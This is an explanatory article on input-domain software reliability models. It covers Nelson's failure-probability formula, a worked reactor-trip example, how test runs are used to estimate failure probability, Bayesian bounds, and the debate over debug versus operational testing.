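# Input-domain reliability models: software reliability as the probability of drawing a failing input

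## What the input-domain model says

An input-domain reliability model measures how dependable a computer program is by its failure probability, the share of its usage that falls on inputs for which it gives a wrong result. Eldred C. Nelson of TRW, an American aerospace and defence contractor, gave the model its standard form in the 1970s. British nuclear engineers reason in the same way when they assess the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. The idea also applies to neural networks, where a misclassified input counts as a failure.

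The definition can sound odd because programs do not fail the way machines do. Pumps wear out, and two from the same production line fail on different days. The National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, point out in a chapter on software reliability that a program does not wear out and gives the same result each time it receives the same set of inputs. If it is wrong on an input once, it is always wrong on that input. Any probability must therefore come from outside the program, and in this model it comes from uncertainty about which input will arrive next.

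### Whether software can be unreliable at all

Programs run in environments that behave randomly, so their wrong outputs arrive at random times even though nothing random happens inside the computer. A flight computer, for example, receives sensor readings that nobody can predict in detail, and each reading leads to a right or a wrong output. Butler and Finelli (1993) make this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to answer an objection from some engineers, who reject the idea of software reliability. The objection is that faults are in a program from the beginning and stay there, so to that extent reliability is a meaningless word: "software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification".

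According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983), a fault lies on some path through the code, and only certain combinations of input values send the program down that path. There are so many combinations that ordinary use looks like random selection among them, which makes the failures look random too. A program that reads just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer checking a million of them per second would need more than half a million years to check them all. Predicting failures without probability would require knowing every failing input and the exact sequence of future inputs, and in practice people know neither.

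Daniels and Tudor (2022) repeat the objection in a sharper form in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They describe mechanical engineers who want a reliability figure for the software component of a system and are unhappy to hear that it is either 1 or 0. But they mainly object to an assumption behind much of the statistics, that running a program is like repeatedly tossing the same coin. They accept that each run ends in success or failure, but argue that the chance of success does not stay the same from one run to the next, because programs store data and the world around them changes.

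Daniels and Tudor report that IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, and that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, rejects such techniques. But neither passage they quote from DO-178C deals with drawing inputs at random and counting failures. One states that developing software to a given level of rigour does not imply a failure rate for it. The other states that the standard gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data, such as program structure or the rate at which testers find defects.

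The blunt version of the objection is wrong because the model concerns how often a particular plant or aircraft will send the program an input on which it fails. That frequency is a matter of degree, even though 1 or 0 is a fair answer to whether any such input exists. Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, whom Daniels and Tudor quote to disagree with them, accept that software fails systematically and say the uncertainty is about when a failing input will occur. The sharper version, that the model's assumptions may not hold in a given case, is harder to dismiss. Whether they hold depends largely on what counts as an input, which is the first thing to settle when setting up the model.

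The reply works only if inputs arrive with some statistical regularity. An attacker who searches for a failing input and then sends it is not choosing inputs at random. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program with a hidden malicious trigger. The program can run normally for years until the right conditions occur, so a failure probability calculated from normal use does not measure the risk from the trigger.

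### The definitions and Nelson's formula

The definitions below use the example of a protection program that reads two measurements from a plant, x and y, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The program must order a shutdown (a "trip") whenever x + y exceeds 1, but the programmer typed 1.1 instead of 1.

The *input domain* is the set of all inputs a program can receive, including any stored state that affects the result. The trip program stores nothing, so its input domain is every pair (x, y) in the unit square. A *run* is one execution of the program on one input; for protection systems, engineers call it a demand. Scoring a run requires an *oracle*, a way to decide whether the output is correct. It could be a specification, a trusted second program or a person's judgement. Here it is the rule that the program must trip above 1.

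The mistyped constant is a *fault*, a defect in the program text that makes the program fail on some inputs. The *failure set* contains all the inputs on which the output violates the specification. For the trip program, it is the diagonal band across the square where x + y is above 1 but no higher than 1.1. On these inputs the program should shut the plant down but does nothing. A fault's *failure region* is the part of the failure set due to that fault. The trip program has only one fault, so its failure region is the whole band.

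The program and its specification together determine all of this. The randomness comes from the *usage distribution*, also called the operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in actual use. Testers may choose inputs with other probabilities, which make up the *test distribution*.

Farr sets out Nelson's model in a few steps. There is a function F that the program should compute, on a finite list of N inputs. The list is finite because only so many values fit into a computer's memory words. Because of its faults the program really computes some other function, F′. On input i the output counts as acceptable if F′(i) lies within a stated tolerance of F(i). Write y(i) = 0 if it does and y(i) = 1 if it does not, and write p(i) for the probability that usage selects input i. The failure probability is then

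P = p(1)y(1) + p(2)y(2) + … + p(N)y(N) = Σ p(i)y(i),

and the reliability per run is 1 − P. The sum adds up the usage probabilities of the failing inputs and ignores the rest. If every input is equally likely, it reduces to the number of failing inputs divided by N. Hecht (1977), in *Measurement, Estimation, and Prediction of Software Reliability*, mentions a definition of that simpler kind and objects that the number of possible inputs is usually too large for anyone to measure it. That is a fair objection to listing the inputs one by one. It does not touch the definition, because testers can estimate P from a sample of runs without ever knowing the full list.

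When inputs are measurements on a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum. With f(x) as the usage density and y(x) as the same 0-or-1 marker,

P = ∫ f(x)y(x) dx,

taken over the whole input domain. In words, P is the probability that an input drawn from the usage distribution lands in the failure set.

### One program, three failure probabilities

Suppose first that usage is uniform over the unit square. The integral for the trip program is then the area of the band between the lines x + y = 1 and x + y = 1.1, where the program fails. The inputs with x + y above 1 form a triangle of area 0.5, and those with x + y above 1.1 form a smaller triangle with legs of 0.9 and area 0.405. The failure probability is therefore 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095.

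Now suppose the plant is in steady operation and both measurements are uniform between 0 and 0.5. Their sum never exceeds 1, so no input reaches the band and the failure probability is 0.

Last, suppose that the plant is going through transients, the disturbances in which a shutdown may become necessary, and that both measurements are uniform between 0.4 and 0.7. The inputs then fill a square of area 0.09. The part of the square below the line x + y = 1 has area 0.02, and the part below x + y = 1.1, the square's diagonal, has area 0.045. The band between the lines therefore has area 0.025, and the probability that an input falls in it is 0.025/0.09, or about 0.278.

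| Usage | Range of x and of y | Failure probability per run |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the whole domain | 0 to 1 | 0.095 |
| Steady operation | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| Transients | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.278 |

The code is the same in every row. A plant could accurately log years of steady operation without one failure of this program, even though the program would fail on more than a quarter of its runs in the conditions it was installed to handle. A reliability figure, however precise, is therefore incomplete without its usage distribution.

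To specify that distribution, Farr reports, Nelson suggested dividing the range of each input variable into subranges and giving each a probability based on anticipated use. In Farr's example, the input is the distance to a target. If about a quarter of all distances will be 3,500 nautical miles or more, that subrange gets a probability of one quarter. For a protection system, the inputs of interest are rare, and engineers have to construct them. At a meeting of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Louis Chu, Athi Varuttamaseni and others presented a way to do this for a control system of the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. They derived accident scenarios from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a structured study of what can go wrong and how likely it is, and drew test inputs from those scenarios.

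Farr thought the biggest drawback of Nelson's model was having to establish the input distribution. The trip example supports him, because changing the distribution moved the computed probability from 0 to 0.278. An engineer who guesses the usage wrongly can be wrong by that much even if they know exactly which inputs fail.

### From one run to many

People who depend on a program mostly care about long stretches of use. If n runs draw their inputs independently from the same distribution, the probability that all of them succeed is

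(1 − P) × (1 − P) × … × (1 − P) = (1 − P)^n.

Butler and Finelli use this model to convert failure probability per run into failure probability over time. If a program handles K inputs per unit of time and each has probability P of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure by time t is 1 − (1 − P)^(Kt). When P is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−KtP). In their example, a system reads 10 inputs per second on a 10-hour mission, and its probability of failure over the whole mission must be no more than one in a billion. The system handles 360,000 inputs during the mission, so the permitted failure probability per input is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

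Independence between runs is a strong assumption. Farr notes that Nelson recognised this, since testers often increase an input variable from one run to the next. Nelson therefore let the input distribution differ by run, with failure probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, and multiplied (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)… instead. This handles a usage distribution that changes from run to run. It handles dependence between runs only if each Pⱼ is the probability that run j fails given that all earlier runs succeeded, which is much harder to determine.

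### Where the model came from, and the models based on time

Nelson set out the model in TRW reports from 1973 onwards and in a 1978 journal article. With Thayer and Lipow, he also carried out a large study of TRW's own projects, published as a report, *Software reliability study* (Thayer, Lipow and Nelson, 1976), and then as a book, *Software reliability* (Thayer, Lipow and Nelson, 1978). The 1976 report extended the model by dividing the input domain into regions, each with its own share of usage. According to *Software Reliability* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, the book is the only wide-ranging public source of detailed data on software development projects, but it fell into obscurity almost at once. Surveys have continued to reprint the model's formula.

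Farr sorts software reliability models by the data they need. Nelson's is a "data domain" model, which uses the number of successful runs out of the total. "Time domain" models use the times at which failures occurred during testing, or the number of failures in each period, to try to predict the next ones. Farr gives time domain models by far the most space because they had received the most attention.

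Butler and Finelli describe how a reliability growth model works. Testers run a program until it fails, programmers repair it, and the testers start again. This produces a series of program versions and times between failures. The model fits a curve to those times and extends it to the latest version, which has had little testing. This appeals to teams because they can claim some benefit from their last repair without a new round of testing.

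Extending the curve beyond the measured data is dangerous. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of debugging. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the six values gives 0.000063 for the next stage. This is a twelfth of the last measured value, although none of the three preceding repairs had even halved the failure probability. The estimate may be correct, but the recent measurements give little reason to expect it.

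An input-domain figure applies to one version of the program under one usage distribution and involves no such extrapolation. Any repair changes the failure set and makes the old figure obsolete. Estimating the figure requires the usage distribution and an oracle, whereas a growth model may need only a log of failure times. The National Academies list Nelson's model among the classical growth models, which is misleading because nothing in his formula represents reliability growth. Their criticism of actual growth models supports the input-domain view. Repairs sometimes introduce new faults, so reliability does not rise steadily. The same software is also likely to have different reliability under different operational profiles, which a model based only on time has trouble representing.

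This choice also depends on the program's purpose. Mueller and colleagues (1981), in *Quantitative Software Reliability Analysis of Computer Codes Relevant to Nuclear Safety*, distinguish programs that perform one task and stop, such as a simulation of a reactor accident, from programs that run continuously, such as a display of live plant data. An analyst who runs the simulation once wants to know the chance that this run is right. A failure rate per hour is close to useless for that, and Mueller and colleagues complain that nearly all the published models they reviewed supplied one. Hecht notes that figures per run and figures per hour can be converted into each other if the processing speed is known, but he advises against pooling statistics from the two settings because they usually produce failures in different ways.

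### What counts as one input

The formula assumes that the input i determines the outcome, so y(i) is either 0 or 1. This is true only if i contains everything that affects the result, including stored state, which people most often leave out.

Daniels and Tudor describe a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. If the counter starts at zero, the program succeeds 65,535 times in a row. On the next run the counter wraps round to zero, and the program is certain to produce a wrong output. Anyone who treated the earlier runs as independent trials with the same chance of failure would have become very confident in the program just before it failed.

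Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the example never defines a trial. A trial needs a known starting state, an input and an outcome, and it must be independent of earlier trials. His own example is a simplified reactor shutdown device that resets all its registers and memory to zero after each shutdown command, before its next activation. Every demand then begins from the same state, so earlier demands cannot affect later ones, and it is reasonable to model them as coin tosses. If the counter keeps its value between runs, the coin-toss model is wrong, and Ladkin thinks it was the engineer's job to notice this.

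Resetting is the cleanest option, but many programs have to keep state between runs. The alternative is to include the state in the input. For the program with the counter, an input is then a pair made up of the incoming data and the counter's current value, and the failure set is every pair in which the counter is at 65,535. At a random moment in a long period of use, each counter value is equally likely, so P is 1/65,536. This figure is correct for a single run, but the product formula still gives a 37 per cent chance of completing 65,536 consecutive runs without a failure, when the true chance is zero. Including the state corrects the definition of P but does not remove the dependence between runs.

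One can also make the run longer, so that a single input is everything the program receives between start-up and shutdown. Separate sessions are much more plausibly independent than successive readings within a session, but the reliability figure then applies only to sessions of that kind. Daniels and Tudor argue that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no confidence that one copy will run for two hours. They are right, because if each run is a one-hour session, the usage distribution includes no input long enough to produce a state that takes ninety minutes to build up.

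The date is a less obvious part of the input. Another of Daniels and Tudor's programs mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Ladkin answers that the date is plainly an input to such a program, and that no statistical model justifies confidence about a kind of input that has never occurred. In Nelson's terms, the failing date had a probability of zero in the usage over those four years. If usage is spread evenly over a full leap-year cycle, its probability is 1 in 1,461, or about 0.0007.

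The list of things that might affect a program's result has no natural end. Daniels and Tudor mention the contents of the memory cache and other software running on the same hardware. If the engineer leaves out a factor that affects the result, the same recorded input will sometimes fail and sometimes not. The model can handle this by letting y(i) be a fraction, the probability of failure given the recorded part of the input. The sum then still gives the right P, but only if the unrecorded part behaves in use as it did in testing. The same method covers programs that use random numbers.

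The failure probability also depends on which runs are counted. For his shutdown device, Ladkin counts only the occasions on which the plant calls for a shutdown. A device that shuts the reactor down for no reason has failed too, but it can do that at any moment, so he treats those failures separately, as a process in continuous time. Under uniform usage, counting only genuine demands doubles the trip program's failure probability from 0.095 to 0.19, because half of all input pairs call for a trip. Both figures are correct, but the first is per run and the second is per demand. Under transients the figure rises from 0.278 to 0.357. In steady operation there are no genuine demands, so the failure probability per demand is undefined.

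### How wrong an output has to be

An oracle also needs a definition of failure, which Hecht says could be a departure from the written specification or from what the user needs. For a contract, he thinks only the specification will do, because no supplier could reasonably commit to satisfying vague expectations. For someone choosing among several mathematics packages, an output that is no use to them is a failure even if it conforms to the specification. Hecht doesn't favor either basis, but he insists that whoever reports the figure should state which one they used.

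Nelson's tolerance is the second part of this choice. In the trip example, suppose the plant's engineers can accept a trip that comes late by up to 0.05. Only sums between 1.05 and 1.1 then count as failures, and under uniform usage the probability of failure drops from 0.095 to 0.046, even though the program has not changed.

A fixed tolerance still treats all errors that exceed it alike, whether they are slight or disastrous. In *An extended domain-based model of software reliability*, Weiss and Weyuker (1988) made the tolerance part of the definition of reliability. They treat reliability as a generalisation of the probability that a program is correct. It depends on the operational input distribution and a tolerance function that describes what level of correctness is acceptable, both supplied by the user. Different tolerance functions give different measures of reliability within one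 framework.

One can also replace the 0-or-1 marker y(i) with a grade. If the penalty for the trip program rises evenly from 0, when x + y is just above 1, to 1, when x + y reaches 1.1, the weighted total under uniform usage is 0.047. This is almost the same as the total with the fixed tolerance of 0.05. The fixed-tolerance total is the probability of an unacceptable run, so one can put it into the product formula. The graded total is an average severity, and raising one minus it to the power n does not give the probability of any particular event.

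### Why the failure regions of several faults do not add up

Real programs have more than one fault. Adding the usage probabilities of the failure regions sometimes gives a close enough estimate of the program's failure probability, but the sum is inaccurate when regions overlap, and the error is more serious when faults interact.

A second fault in the trip program might treat any x above 0.9 as a sign of a broken sensor and prevent a trip. Under uniform usage, this fault alone would cause missed trips with probability 0.095, by coincidence the same as the first. The two failure regions overlap in an area of 0.01, where either fault alone would prevent the trip. With both faults present, the failure probability is 0.095 + 0.095 − 0.01 = 0.18, whereas adding the two probabilities gives 0.19. If each fault causes failures throughout its own region regardless of the other, the sum can overestimate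 the failure probability but not underestimate it.

If the second fault instead adds 0.1 to x + y before the program compares the total with its threshold of 1.1, the two errors cancel and the program trips exactly when it should. With the correct threshold, the added 0.1 would cause needless trips whenever x + y lay between 0.9 and 1, again with probability 0.095. The two faults' separate failure probabilities therefore sum to 0.19, but the true failure probability with both present is 0. A programmer who removes only the added 0.1 raises the failure probability from 0 to 0.095.

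Two faults can also interact to cause failures that neither would cause alone. If two errors each delay the trip by 0.03, each stays within a tolerance of 0.05, but together they exceed it. The separate failure probabilities then add up to 0 while the program's actual failure probability is above 0, so the sum is not a safe upper limit. Mueller and colleagues' definitions allow a single failure to result from one or more faults.

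The failure region of a fault is therefore ambiguous unless one also says which other faults are present. The failure set of the current program is unambiguous, so P should be calculated from that set, which has to be determined again after every repair.

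## Estimating the failure probability from test runs

Testers cannot list the failure set of a real program and add up its usage probabilities, as one can for the trip program, so they estimate the total from a sample, much as pollsters estimate a vote. The error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possible inputs, so a program with 18 billion billion inputs needs about as many tests as one with a million to reach the same accuracy.

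### Counting failures

Before testing, the testers settle the program version, the usage distribution, and what counts as a run and as a failure. They then draw n inputs independently at random from the usage distribution. They run the program on each input from its proper starting state, and the oracle judges each output. If f of the n runs fail, Nelson's estimate of the failure probability P is f/n.

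*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, recommends this procedure for other reasons too. It is easy to automate, which makes large numbers of tests affordable, and it tends to reveal first the faults that would cause the most failures in use.

The number of failures in n runs follows a binomial distribution, so the estimate has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n). Suppose the trip program runs on 1,000 inputs spread uniformly over its domain and fails on 95 of them. The estimate is 0.095 with a standard error of 0.0093, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.077 to 0.113.

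The normal approximation is unreliable when failures are few. With 2 failures in 1,000 runs, it gives a 95 per cent interval that extends below zero. The exact method sets the upper limit at the value of P for which the probability of two or fewer failures is 2.5 per cent, and the lower limit at the value for which the probability of two or more failures is 2.5 per cent. This gives an interval of 0.00024 to 0.0072, with an upper limit about 30 times the lower.

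Estimating a small failure probability precisely takes many runs. Salganik (2000), in *Using Time and Stochastic Models for Software Reliability Forecasting and Analysis*, calculates that estimating a failure probability of 0.001 to within 10 per cent takes about 100,000 runs. With that many runs, however, 10 per cent is only one standard error, so the estimate would miss by more than that about a third of the time. The testers would need about 384,000 runs to be 95 per cent confident of coming within 10 per cent.

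Often a buyer only needs to know whether to accept the program. Salganik suggests using sequential analysis for this, Abraham Wald's method in which testers weigh the evidence after every run and stop once it is strong enough. Suppose the buyer wants to accept a program whose failure probability is 0.0001 and reject one whose failure probability is 0.001, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. After each run, the testers calculate how probable the results so far would be at each failure probability, and divide the figure for 0.0001 by the figure for 0.001. The buyer accepts the program if this ratio reaches 19 and rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/19. Each success raises the ratio by about 0.09 per cent, and each failure divides it by 10. If the program never fails, the buyer accepts it after 3,270 runs. One failure postpones acceptance by about 2,560 runs, and two failures within the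 first 1,850 or so lead to rejection.

### Weighting the results by usage

Testers seldom draw all their inputs from the usage distribution. Hecht points out that they choose tests that stress the program more than normal operation would, so f/n comes out too high. Suppose that 99 per cent of the trip program's runs are in steady operation and 1 per cent in transients. The testers care more about transients, so they use 100 of their 1,000 tests on them. Of these, 28 fail, while none of the 900 steady tests fails. The raw ratio is 28/1,000, or 0.028.

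Brown and Lipow proposed a correction in 1975, which Hecht describes. The testers divide the input domain into strata and find the failure rate in each one separately. They multiply each rate by the stratum's share of usage, w, and add up the results:

P ≈ w(1)f(1)/n(1) + w(2)f(2)/n(2) + … = Σ w(j)f(j)/n(j).

| Stratum | Share of usage | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
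| Steady operation | 0.99 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transients | 0.01 | 100 | 28 | 0.28 | 0.0028 |

The weighted estimate is 0.0028, a tenth of the raw ratio, because transients make up 10 per cent of the tests but only 1 per cent of usage. The true value is 0.01 × 0.278, or 0.00278.

Testing transients heavily also makes the estimate more precise. If the testers had drawn 1,000 inputs from the usage distribution, they would have expected only ten transients and about three failures, and the standard error would have been 0.0017. With 100 transient tests, it is 0.00045. They would need nearly 14,000 tests drawn from the usage distribution to get the same precision.

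That smaller standard error assumes that the program never fails in steady operation, which is true, but the testers don't know it. After 900 passes, they can be 97.5 per cent confident only that the steady failure rate is at most 0.0041. The corresponding limit for transients is 0.379. Steady operation has 99 per cent of the weight, so the weighted sum of the two limits is 0.0078, and the testers can be at least 95 per cent confident that P is no higher than that. Most of the gap between 0.0028 and 0.0078 comes from the uncertainty about steady operation, even though no test failed there.

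Sampling theory's rule for dividing a fixed number of tests among strata is to give each stratum a number proportional to w(j)√(P(j)(1 − P(j))), where P(j) is the stratum's failure rate. The testers have to guess those rates. If they suspected that one steady run in 10,000 might fail, the rule would assign more than two-thirds of the tests to steady operation, even though a transient input is almost 3,000 times as likely to cause a failure.

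Brown and Lipow illustrated their method with a program that reads three numbers and decides whether they are the sides of an equilateral, isosceles or scalene triangle, or of no triangle. Each type was a stratum, and they assumed that all inputs within a stratum were equally prone to failure. Hecht doubted this, since the program might handle whole numbers correctly but fail on very large or very small numbers. The assumption matters when testers pick a few convenient triangles by hand, but the estimate doesn't depend on it when they draw the inputs within each stratum according to usage, because f(j)/n(j) is then an unbiased estimate of the stratum's overall failure rate.

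The usage shares are harder to get right. Hecht says that the estimate remains acceptable even if they are somewhat wrong, which is reasonable when all strata fail at similar rates. In the trip example, the rates differ so much that the failure probability would double if transients made up 2 per cent of usage instead of 1.

### When no test fails

If no test fails, f/n is 0, whether the testers ran ten tests or ten million. Hecht mentions a convention, borrowed from hardware engineering, of counting a third of a failure in such cases, but he calls it arbitrary. An upper limit on P is more useful, and it follows from the formula for repeated runs. A program with failure probability P passes n independent tests with probability (1 − P)^n. To rule out a failure probability of 0.001 or more at 95 per cent confidence, n must be large enough that such a program would pass every test at most 5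 per cent of the time:

(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The testers therefore need 2,995 tests without a failure. When P is small, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the number of tests needed is roughly 3/P. At 99 per cent confidence, it is about 4.6/P.

The 95 per cent means that a program with a failure probability of 0.001 or more would pass the tests at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that this program's failure probability is below 0.001, because that also depends on how likely the program was to be below 0.001 before testing.

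Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a test of this kind for the software protecting a nuclear reactor. The target was a failure probability of 0.001 per demand. The utility planned to run 5,000 realistic demands, generated by its own simulator, without a failure. A run of 4,603 would have been enough for 99 per cent confidence that the software met the target. The utility offered the demonstration voluntarily, and the licensing decision rested on qualitative arguments.

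### Adding prior beliefs

A Bayesian estimate includes what the assessor believed before the tests. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, derived formulas that combine random test results with information about the input distribution and prior assumptions about P. The usual way to express such assumptions is a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. After f failures in n runs, the estimate of P is

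(a + f)/(a + b + n).

Setting a and b to 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every value of P is equally likely before testing. If no test fails, the estimate is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.00033 after 2,995 tests.

The uniform prior is very pessimistic about most programs. It gives an untested program an even chance of failing on more than half its runs, and only one chance in a thousand of having P below 0.001. An assessor who thought P had about an even chance of being below 0.001 could choose a = 0.1 and b = 1. The same 2,995 passes would then give an estimate of 0.000033, a tenth of the estimate from the uniform prior. When there are no failures and many tests, the estimate is almost proportional to a, so anyone who reports it has to justify the choice of a.

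Upper limits are less controversial if the prior is uniform. Littlewood and Wright prove that the Bayesian calculation then requires one test fewer than the classical one, 4,602 instead of 4,603. In the Bayesian calculation, the 99 per cent is the probability that P is below 0.001, but only for someone who accepts the prior.

They also warn against assuming that a program that passes certainly has a failure probability of 0.001 or less, since there is still a 1 per cent chance that it is higher, perhaps much higher. They think it better to estimate how likely the program is to handle a given number of future demands without failing. With a uniform prior, a program that has passed n tests will handle the next m demands without failing with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 passes, that probability is 99 per cent for the next 46 demands but only 50 per cent for the next 4,603.

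### After a failure

If a safety system fails during the test, the engineers have to repair it, because a regulator will not accept a known fault. One proposal is to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the test. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, because it ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes, and the failure may be a sign of poor work throughout. Almost any program will also pass eventually if the engineers can repeat the same test without limit.

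Littlewood and Wright propose instead that the failure should continue to count after the repair. For 99 per cent confidence that P is below 0.001, one failure raises the total number of demands required from 4,602 to 6,635. A program that fails on the 1,000th demand must therefore pass another 5,635, a longer test than the original. If it fails on the 4,602nd, it needs only 2,033 more. The rule is conservative because it gives no credit for the repair, but it assumes, as they acknowledge, that the repair has not made the program worse.

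### Failure rates too low to test

A few thousand tests can support a claimed failure probability of 0.001. The ten-hour flight described earlier allows at most one chance in a billion of failure. Butler and Finelli calculate that this requires a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies of the system running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

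Reliability growth models do not help much. Butler and Finelli took the six programs from Nagel and Skrivan's experiment and assumed that each would keep improving along its fitted line until it met the requirement. They calculated that testers would need 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program, to find the last fault along the way.

The conclusion depends on how often inputs arrive. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same requirement falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli see little practical use in this result because flight controls handle ten or more inputs per second, slow systems usually spend longer on each input, and checking the output also takes time.

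One solution is to require less reliability from the software. The reactor's protection system needed a failure probability of only 0.001 because it was backed up by a simpler secondary system that contained no software. The safety case then depends partly on the two systems not failing together. Butler and Finelli reject that assumption for separately written versions of the same program, because no feasible experiment could confirm it at very low failure rates. The assumption is more plausible for two systems that work in different ways.

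Another option is to combine the tests with other evidence. A year of continuous testing without a failure supports a failure rate of at most about 0.00034 per hour at 95 per cent confidence. The flight system's rate must be no higher than 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so the other evidence would have to justify lowering the bound by a factor of more than three million.

Jeffrey Voas and co-authors proposed using a program's testability, the probability that a test will reveal a failure if the program is faulty, to judge whether faults remain after a series of passing tests. Suppose an analyst can show that any fault in the program would cause at least one failure per 1,000 runs on average, and initially assigns a 50% probability to the program having no faults. After 20,000 runs without a failure, the probability that a fault remains is at most about two in a billion.

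This is a strong result for only 20,000 tests, but nearly all of it comes from the premise. A program that fails once in a million runs would pass the same tests 98 per cent of the time, and the analyst has assumed that such programs are ruled out. Justifying that assumption by testing would be as hard as the original problem. A mathematical proof might justify it, but then the claim would rest mainly on the proof. Butler and Finelli are right about what tests can show on their own, and the replies succeed only to the extent that their additional evidence is defensible.

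### Testing by usage or hunting for faults

Many testers care more about improving reliability than measuring it, and believe the way to improve it is to look for faults where they expect them. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares this "debug testing" with "operational testing", which draws inputs from usage. Debug testers might try values at the edge of a permitted range, or choose inputs that together execute every statement in the program. Supporters of Cleanroom, a development method that generally omits debug testing, argue that operational testing finds faults in proportion to their importance. The testing expert Boris Beizer replied that Cleanroom leads to false confidence.

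Earlier studies, including one by Hamlet and Taylor in 1990, compared random testing with partition testing, which divides the input domain into parts and tests each one. They compared the methods by their probability of producing at least one failure. According to Frankl and colleagues, random testing was surprisingly competitive but seldom better. Hamlet and Taylor observed that partition testing works better when failing inputs are concentrated in some of the parts, as the trip program's failing inputs are in transients.

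Frankl and colleagues ask instead how reliable the program is after programmers have repaired every fault that the tests revealed. In the simplest case, the program has a single failure region. An input from usage falls in that region with probability q, and a debug test does so with probability d. After T tests, the expected failure probability is q(1 − q)^T with operational testing and q(1 − d)^T with debug testing, so debug testing is better if d is greater than q. If the two kinds of test differ in cost, and the budget pays for T(D) debug tests or T(R) operational ones, debug testing is better when d × T(D) exceeds q × T(R), provided that d and q are small.

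For the trip program, with usage that is 99 per cent steady, q is 0.00278. Debug testers who suspect transients and test only those have a d of 0.278. After 20 tests, they have a 99.9 per cent chance of having found the fault, whereas operational testers have about a 5 per cent chance. If the debug testers suspect steady operation instead and test only that, their d is 0 and they will never find the fault.

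When a program has several failure regions, a testing method that finds more faults can leave it less reliable than one that finds fewer. Suppose one region accounts for 1 per cent of usage and ten others account for 0.001 per cent each. Debug testers hit each small region with probability 0.05 per test and the large one with probability 0.001. After 100 tests, they will have repaired about ten faults on average, and the expected failure probability is 0.009. Operational testers will have repaired fewer than one on average, but the expected failure probability is 0.004, because they are most likely to find the fault that causes most of the failures.

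A program that is already very reliable will almost never fail an operational test, so Frankl and colleagues conclude that only debug testing offers any hope of improving it further. But debug testing may find only faults that make no practical difference, and it cannot demonstrate that the program has become reliable enough.

Their models assume that the oracle is perfect, that failure regions do not overlap and that every tester repairs a given failure successfully and in the same way. They consider the last assumption unrealistic in many cases, since programmers can repair the same failure in different ways and remove different sets of failing inputs. The models also leave out the cost of repairs.

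Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, add that the average result can be a poor guide to choosing a testing method. In a hypothetical example, one method leaves programs with an average failure probability of 0.01 and another with 0.015, but 4 per cent of the first method's programs end up above 0.025, compared with less than 0.1 per cent of the second's. A buyer who needs a failure probability below 0.025 should prefer the second method.

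Pizza and Strigini also point out that testers choose their methods without knowing which faults a particular program contains, so a tester's skill is an average over many similar programs. Two methods with the same average can leave very different numbers of faults. Suppose debug tests each detect a fault with probability 0.02 in half of all programs and never detect it in the other half, while operational tests each detect it with probability 0.01 in every program. Both methods average 0.01, but after 500 tests the fault survives debug testing in half the programs and operational testing in fewer than 1 per cent. They conclude that the case for operational testing is stronger than earlier studies suggested.

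Debug testing is better when testers have good reason to think they know where the important faults are, and operational testing is better when they don't. Nobody can measure d in advance, because it depends on undiscovered faults. A team that can do both kinds of testing can hunt for faults first, then draw fresh inputs from usage to measure the finished version's reliability. Mitchell (2001), in *A Software Reliability Model Combining Representative and Directed Testing*, uses both kinds of test in one reliability model.

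### Signs of a bad estimate

A low failure count may mean that the oracle misses failures. If the oracle for the trip program is a second program whose author copied the same mistyped 1.1, every test will pass. Conversely, an oracle that rejects one correct output in 1,000 will make a perfect program appear to have a failure probability of 0.001. Anyone judging the estimate should ask whether the oracle has been tried on outputs known to be wrong and whether each reported failure has been checked.

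It also matters whether the tests were run before or after the last repair. If programmers worked on the program until it passed a certain set of tests, its success on those tests is no evidence about other inputs. Repeating the same tests doesn't help either. If testers draw 300 inputs and run each one ten times from the same starting state, the 3,000 passes justify the same upper limit as 300 would, about 0.01. Repeats that occur by chance in independent draws from usage do count.

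Draws can also depend on one another without being identical. Suppose testers take 3,000 consecutive readings from a plant's log, and the measurements barely change over 100 readings. They have closer to 30 independent tests, which would support an upper limit no lower than about 0.1. State stored from one run to the next can also make runs dependent. IEC 61508 includes a table of figures for statistical testing, and Ladkin says safety consultants have many anecdotes about clients who want to use them without first checking that their runs are independent.

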